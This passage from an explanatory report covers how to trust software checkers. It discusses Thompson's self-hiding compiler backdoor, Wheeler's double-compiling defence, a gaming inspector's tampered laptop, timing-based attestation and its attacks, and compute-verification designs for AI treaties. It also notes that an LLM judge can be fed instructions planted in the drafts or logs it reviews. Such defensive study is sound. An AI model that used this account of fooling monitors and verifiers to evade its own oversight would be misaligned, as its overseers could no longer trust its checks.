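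A software checker can fail for three reasons. Somebody may have replaced the approved checker with another program, the approved checker may contain a bug, or the task may be one that no program can do in every case. A hash can reveal a replaced checker but not a bug, and fixing bugs doesn't solve the third problem.

### A compiler that hides its own alteration

Before installing a checker, a careful hospital might read its source code, the text that programmers write. But a computer runs an executable, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from that text. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, used a prize lecture to explain why reading the source isn't enough. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, built up the attack in three steps:

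1. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, and it can carry any amount of extra code along in the copy.
2. A compiler's executable can contain information that its source no longer states. Programmers write the C compiler in C. Suppose they want it to accept a new symbol, \v, for the vertical tab character. In one version of the source they state that \v means character number 11, and they compile it. After that, the source can simply define \v as \v, because the existing executable contains the number and copies it into every later version.
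3. Thompson added two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognised the source of Unix's login program and made the compiled version accept a password that Thompson knew. The other recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into the new executable. Thompson could then delete both from the source.

Afterwards, anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong. Recompiling the compiler from its clean source wouldn't help, since the old executable would put the hidden code back. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." The same attack would work in other programs that process programs, and even in a processor's microcode, where it would be much harder to find.

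A corrupted compiler is also a problem for attestation. To check Jin and colleagues' proof that a filter ran, users build the wrapper from public source code and compare its measurement with the attested one. If the developer and the users use the same corrupted compiler, every copy contains the same hidden code, so the measurements match.

### Compiling with a second compiler

An obvious test is to recompile the compiler from its source and see whether the same file comes out. A corrupted compiler passes, because it reproduces itself. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, adds a second, unrelated compiler. Suppose that A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source, and T is the other compiler. In the simplest case, where A's makers used A's own source to build it, the test goes like this:

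1. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile S again, this time with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit for bit.

In one line, the test is whether

> compile(S, using compile(S, using T)) = A

B will differ from A because T generates different machine instructions. But A and B should both do what S specifies, so they should produce the same output from the same input. Wheeler compares this to compiling a program that prints the value of 2 + 2 with two C compilers. The executables will differ, but both will print 4.

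If A contains Thompson's hidden code and T doesn't, then B and C are clean, so C differs from A. Wheeler formally proved that, under certain assumptions, if C matches A, then A corresponds to its source. He also tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted small Lisp compiler, and it detected the corruption.

The assumptions are fairly modest. T must handle the programming language as S requires and must not contain hidden code that affects this job. T can be slow, or even malicious in other ways. The compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. The machines that run the test and the program that compares the files must also be sound.

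A match still doesn't show that the compiler is harmless, because any malicious code written openly into S will be in both A and C. Somebody therefore has to read S. Wheeler's method makes that reading worthwhile, and source code is far easier to review than machine instructions. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either, since Wheeler found that many organisations hadn't recorded enough information to rebuild their own executables exactly.

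T may be too slow or have too few features to use for everything, and if it were used for everything, an attacker would only have to corrupt T. With the double-compiling test, the attacker has to corrupt both compilers, and anyone can repeat the test with a third.

The method has no ready equivalent for a model's weights. Training corresponds to compiling, but it involves randomness and rounding, so a second training run on different machines would produce different weights even if everyone was honest.

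### The inspector's laptop

In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, a computer programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, secretly wrote a program for the laptops that the board's agents used to check that slot machines were working correctly. Harris was one of only five people who reviewed electronic games like keno for the board, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Former Control Board worker, ‘Fixer’ and a woman are in ‘Black Book’*.

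The Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term* describes how an agent's laptop installed a cheat when the agent connected it to a slot machine. The machine would then pay a jackpot after a player bet a particular sequence of coins. A machine could therefore have been sound until the agent inspected it. Prosecutors put the illegal jackpots at $42,000 or more, though nobody knew the real total. A judge in Reno sentenced Harris to seven years in prison.

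No check of the laptops exposed the scheme. Harris had also worked out how to predict the winning numbers in keno, using the game's secret source code, which manufacturers had to give regulators for verification. In January 1995 an accomplice won $100,000 at keno in an Atlantic City casino. The casino became suspicious because the accomplice asked for cash and had no identification.

Someone other than Harris might have discovered the change by comparing a hash of the laptop's software with an approved value. A read-only connection for the laptop would have prevented the damage. The hospital could restrict its own verifier in the same way, because the verifier has to receive evidence but doesn't need permission to change the drafting system.

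### Can a machine check itself?

A verifier can't usefully report its own hash, for the same reason that the provider's serving program can't. A TPM solves this from underneath, but many cheap devices have no such chip. Researchers therefore tried to use time as evidence, in schemes such as SWATT and Pioneer:

1. An outside verifier sends the device a random number.
2. The device computes a checksum over its memory, reading it in an order that depends on that number.
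3. The verifier compares the answer with the correct one and also measures how long the device took.

Malware could keep a copy of the original program elsewhere and redirect the checksum's reads to it, but it would have to test each address first. If a normal read takes 10 processor cycles and the test adds one, a checksum that should take 10 seconds will take 11.

This works only if nobody can compute the checksum faster than the verifier expects, the device has no help from a faster machine, and the verifier knows the exact hardware. Castelluccia, Francillon and colleagues (2009) attacked SWATT and a related family of schemes on ordinary wireless sensors. Their two general methods were to build malware out of pieces of the device's legitimate code, and to compress the legitimate code to free enough memory to hide the malware. They also argued that the schemes would be hard to repair.

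The measurement leaves room for cheating. Gligor and Woo (2019), in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*, point out that verifiers typically allow 0.2% to 2.6% of extra time because processors don't always run at exactly the same speed. Pioneer's checksum took about 765 seconds on average on one small computer with 512 MB of memory. On a run of that length, the allowance would be about 1.5 to 20 seconds, which would give malware at least 1.5 billion cycles on a processor that completes a billion cycles a second.

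Gligor and Woo replace the checksum with a calculation that they can prove nobody can do faster or in less memory. It treats the words in memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the memory held just 2, 3 and 4, and the verifier chose x = 5, the device would compute

> (2 × 5 + 3) × 5 + 4 = 69

This method, called Horner's rule, takes two multiplications and two additions. If malware had changed the 3 to a 6, the answer would be 84. In the real version, the device first scrambles each word using *k* random numbers from the verifier. These numbers also fill the device's registers, so malware has nowhere to keep its own data. To check *d* + 1 words, any program needs at least *k* + 22 words of memory and (6*k* − 4) × 6*d* units of time, except with a tiny probability.

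They call the result unconditional because it needs no secret keys or trusted chips, and it holds however much computing power the attacker has. There are still conditions in the ordinary sense:

- A trusted verifier has to sit next to the machine, with a source of true random numbers and a connection that doesn't pass through any device under test.
- The specifications of the processor and of every device controller have to be correct.
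- Every processor in the machine has to do its calculation at the same time. Otherwise a disk controller could help the main processor to cheat, or infect it again after the check.
- Nothing may interrupt the calculation, and the device has to switch off or clear its caches, the small fast memories that make timing unpredictable.

For a machine with 16 processors and controllers, the chance that malware survives one check is then below one in 8 million, and the chance that it survives two checks is below one in 70 trillion. Gligor and Woo estimated that covering the same 512 MB would take close to 700 seconds, slightly less than Pioneer would take.

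Those proofs concern a mathematical model of a computer. In *TrustCheckpoints*, Doku and Dinda (2025) describe what they call the first working implementation, built on a small commercial board. It checks 192 KB of fast memory 500 times in about 10 seconds, which is enough to detect malware consisting of a single instruction. To survive, the malware has to swap places with the legitimate contents on each pass, using slower memory, and the small delays add up.

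This method is delicate because it works only if the attacker can't alter the hardware, a separate trusted microcontroller does the timing, the processor's clock stays fixed, and the chip stays cool. Overheating can slow a scan by tens of milliseconds. Even when these conditions hold, the machine hasn't really checked itself, since the result depends on an external trusted device and its clock.

None of this would work over the hospital's internet connection, because network delays vary too much and the provider could hand the calculation to a faster machine.

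### Small checkers and several checkers

Even if the hospital runs exactly the checker it approved, the checker may have bugs. Lean limits the harm such bugs can do by leaving the final check to its small kernel. A bug in the large programs that search for proofs can make them miss a proof, but a sound kernel will still reject any invalid proof they produce. People therefore have to examine only the kernel closely.

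A small kernel can still be wrong, as Trail of Bits' fake proof showed. But once the kernel is fixed, anyone can settle doubts about earlier results by running the existing proofs through the corrected version. The hospital could do the same with its monitor if it kept the traces as well as the verdicts.

Another safeguard is to have different people write several checkers and require a proof to pass all of them. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP passed three. The checkers' error rates can be multiplied only if their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each of three checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in 1,000, all three will accept only one in a billion. But if one bad proof in 10,000 depends on a rule so confusing that all three programmers misread it, the combined error rate is at least one in 10,000, or 100,000 times the calculated rate.

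In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran a million test inputs through programs written separately to the same specification, to see whether they would fail independently. Wheeler recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, perhaps because some parts of a specification are harder than others. He argues that this doesn't undermine double-compiling, because writing code that copies itself into later compilers takes clever, deliberate work, and two teams are very unlikely to write the same code by accident. His argument is weaker for ordinary bugs, which people who use several proof checkers have to worry about.

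A programmer can also prove a checker correct. VeriMon is a monitor for rules in temporal logic, like the hospital's rule about deletions. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that its verdicts match the rule's mathematical meaning. When they ran the verified algorithm and two unverified monitors on the same rules and traces, the outputs sometimes disagreed.

This moves the regress to Isabelle's kernel, which the proof depends on, but doesn't end it. It is still an improvement, because one widely used kernel can support any number of monitors. However, the proof covers only the monitoring algorithm. Even a perfectly verified monitor would have treated each invitation to Slack as an approval, because Kekatos and colleagues' mistake was in the list of keywords that produced the monitor's events.

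### What no checker can do

Some checking tasks are impossible for any program. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no checker can decide correctly, for every program, whether that program has the property.

The proof relies on an earlier result. Alan Turing had shown that no program can decide, for every program M and input w, whether M eventually stops when given w. Now suppose that a checker, D, could always tell whether a program will ever email a patient's record to a stranger. Somebody could write this program:

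> simulate M on w; when it stops, email a record to a stranger

The program sends the email only if M stops on w. D's verdict on the program could therefore be used to determine whether M stops on w. Turing proved that no program can do this for every M and w, so D can't exist.

In the 1980s, Fred Cohen gave a shorter argument about computer viruses. Suppose that D always recognises a virus. Then somebody could write a program, V, that runs D on its own code, which is possible because programs can reproduce their own source:

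> if D(V) = "virus", do nothing; otherwise, infect other files

If D labels V a virus, V is harmless. If D labels it harmless, V spreads. Either way D is wrong.

These theorems rule out a checker that always gives an answer, is always right, and works for every program. A checker that gives up any one of these can still be useful:

- It can reject everything it can't establish to be safe. Necula's proof-carrying code works this way, and the cost is that it turns away some safe programs.
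- It can examine one run. A monitor needs to know only whether this agent has deleted something without approval so far.
- It can examine one output, as Freivalds' test does with a product of two tables.
- It can accept only a restricted kind of program, such as one in which every loop has a fixed limit.

Language models are difficult to check because they have so many possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 tokens long. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a model that reads and writes a limited number of tokens, because the model always stops and has a finite number of possible inputs, which a checker could in principle try one by one. The theorem does apply to an agent that writes and runs its own programs, if a checker has to predict what any program it might write will do.

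### Collecting evidence separately from judging it

A checker that has to interpret its input can't be very small, but a device that only records evidence for others to evaluate later can be. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), bases a design on this division in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The design is for rival states that have agreed to limit their use of AI and don't trust each other's chips, software or companies.

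The recording devices are network taps. A splitter made of fused glass fibres copies the light travelling into and out of the operator's AI servers, and a fixed circuit hashes the data. The circuit runs no software and doesn't interpret what it hashes. Only the hashes go to the other state, the verifier, while the operator keeps the data. The operator recomputes the hashes to check that the tap sends out nothing else.

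The evaluation comes later, in an isolated facility inside the operator's data centre:

1. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random.
2. The operator supplies the matching data. If any is missing or has the wrong hash, the operator has failed the check.
3. At least three computers from different supply chains examine the data. The operator trusts one, the verifier another, and a third party the last. Each reruns the model on the recorded input and checks whether its use followed the agreed rules.
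4. If all the computers agree, a very short verdict leaves the facility. If they don't, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Rerunning a large model takes powerful hardware that neither side can fully verify. Each party therefore puts a small, trusted device in charge of an untrusted GPU. The device sends the GPU the input but not the operator's claimed output, so that a corrupted GPU can't simply copy it. The device then compares the GPU's output with the claimed one itself. TrustGuard, an earlier research system, similarly put a small checker between an untrusted processor and the outside world. Its hardware design was 3,543 lines long, which is short enough for formal verification to be realistic.

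The division makes the complicated part, the evaluation software, easier to replace. If somebody finds a flaw in it, the parties can install a better version and re-examine old records, so a cheater has to fool future versions as well as the current one.

Cankaya also suggests an optional test that resembles Doku and Dinda's. The verifier fills a server's memory with random data, then asks for pieces of it within a deadline. Reading from the server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds, so the deadline can reveal whether the data has been moved elsewhere. If the data stays in the server's memory, it leaves little room for a hidden program. Nobody has yet demonstrated this test over a data centre's network.

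The design still relies on many assumptions. Guards and sensors have to watch the site, and inspectors have to confirm that the operator's servers have no other connection, including through radio signals or power lines. The three computers must not share a weakness. The verifier must also know about every data centre, because taps in one reveal nothing about the others. One of the verifier's computers could leak information one bit at a time through deliberate wrong answers, so the parties would need to agree on a limit for such faults.

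It is also a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. How to install and power the taps securely is still unresolved. But the draft doesn't depend on proving that a complex chip is trustworthy, which seems wise, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing how it treats the silicon, without adding any circuits. The change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

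### When the checker is a learned model

Recomputation can show whether the operator ran the declared model, which is a precise question. Cankaya expects the evaluation facility to use language models as inspectors for imprecise questions, such as whether the operator used the model to plan a fraud. The hospital's judge is the same kind of checker. A hash can confirm that it is the approved judge, but nobody can prove it correct the way VeriMon's developers proved their monitor correct.

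Shared errors are a bigger problem here than with proof checkers. Suppose the drafting model makes a serious mistake in 100 of 10,000 drafts, and the judge misses one mistake in ten. If the misses are unrelated to the kind of mistake, 10 bad drafts get through. But if 30 of the 100 mistakes come from an abbreviation that both models misread in the same way, the judge misses all 30 and 7 of the other 70, so 37 get through. A second judge that also misreads the abbreviation that way would catch most of the 7 but none of the 30.

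Buying the judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The committee could measure how much of the problem remains by having doctors look for mistakes in drafts that the judge has passed. An overall accuracy score from the judge's developer wouldn't show how much remains.

The judge also reads text written by the system it is checking, such as a draft or a log, and that text can contain instructions addressed to the judge. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness, because nothing written in a proof can make it skip a step. Cankaya lists resistance to such instructions as an unsolved problem. Restricting the judge to a few fixed answers, such as true, false or unsure, limits what it can reveal if it follows such an instruction, but it can still return the wrong answer.

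Random sampling is also less reassuring with a learned inspector. By the same calculation as for AFTUNE's random audits, 3,000 clean samples give 95% confidence that violations make up no more than 0.1% of the records, assuming the inspector detects every violation it examines. If it detects only half of them, the same 3,000 samples support a limit of 0.2%. If it never detects one kind of violation, no number of samples can put an upper limit on how common that kind is.

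### Where to stop

Since every checker depends on something, the hospital has to decide which assumptions it is willing to leave unchecked. The main ways of stopping the regress rest on different ones:

| Way to stop | Example | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A TPM or TEE that measures the checker | The maker built it correctly, its keys are secret, and nobody has tampered with the machine |
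| Diversity | Wheeler's second compiler | The checkers don't share a fault, and no attacker has reached all of them |
| Smallness | A proof kernel, or a network tap that only hashes | The few remaining lines or circuits are right, and so is whatever runs them |
| Physical separation | An isolated evaluation facility with one-way links | The guards and inspectors do their work, and there is no hidden way in or out |
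| Public evidence | A published Lean proof, or paper ballots | The evidence is complete, and somebody competent actually examines it |

Hardware is the most convenient option for a customer, but it isn't enough on its own when the provider owns the machine, because its memory and keys can be attacked. Diversity works best against deliberate, hidden changes and worst against mistakes that different people tend to make independently. Physical separation is expensive, so it is better suited to verifying a treaty than to checking a discharge summary.

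With public evidence, unlike the rest, nobody has to choose one final checker. Anyone who doubts Lean's result can write another checker. Software independence in voting rests on the same idea, since people who doubt a count can ask to see the paper ballots. The hospital can't publish its patients' notes, but it can keep the notes, drafts, traces and attestation evidence where neither the provider nor its own IT department can alter them. If its verifier later turns out to be faulty, a different one can check the same records.
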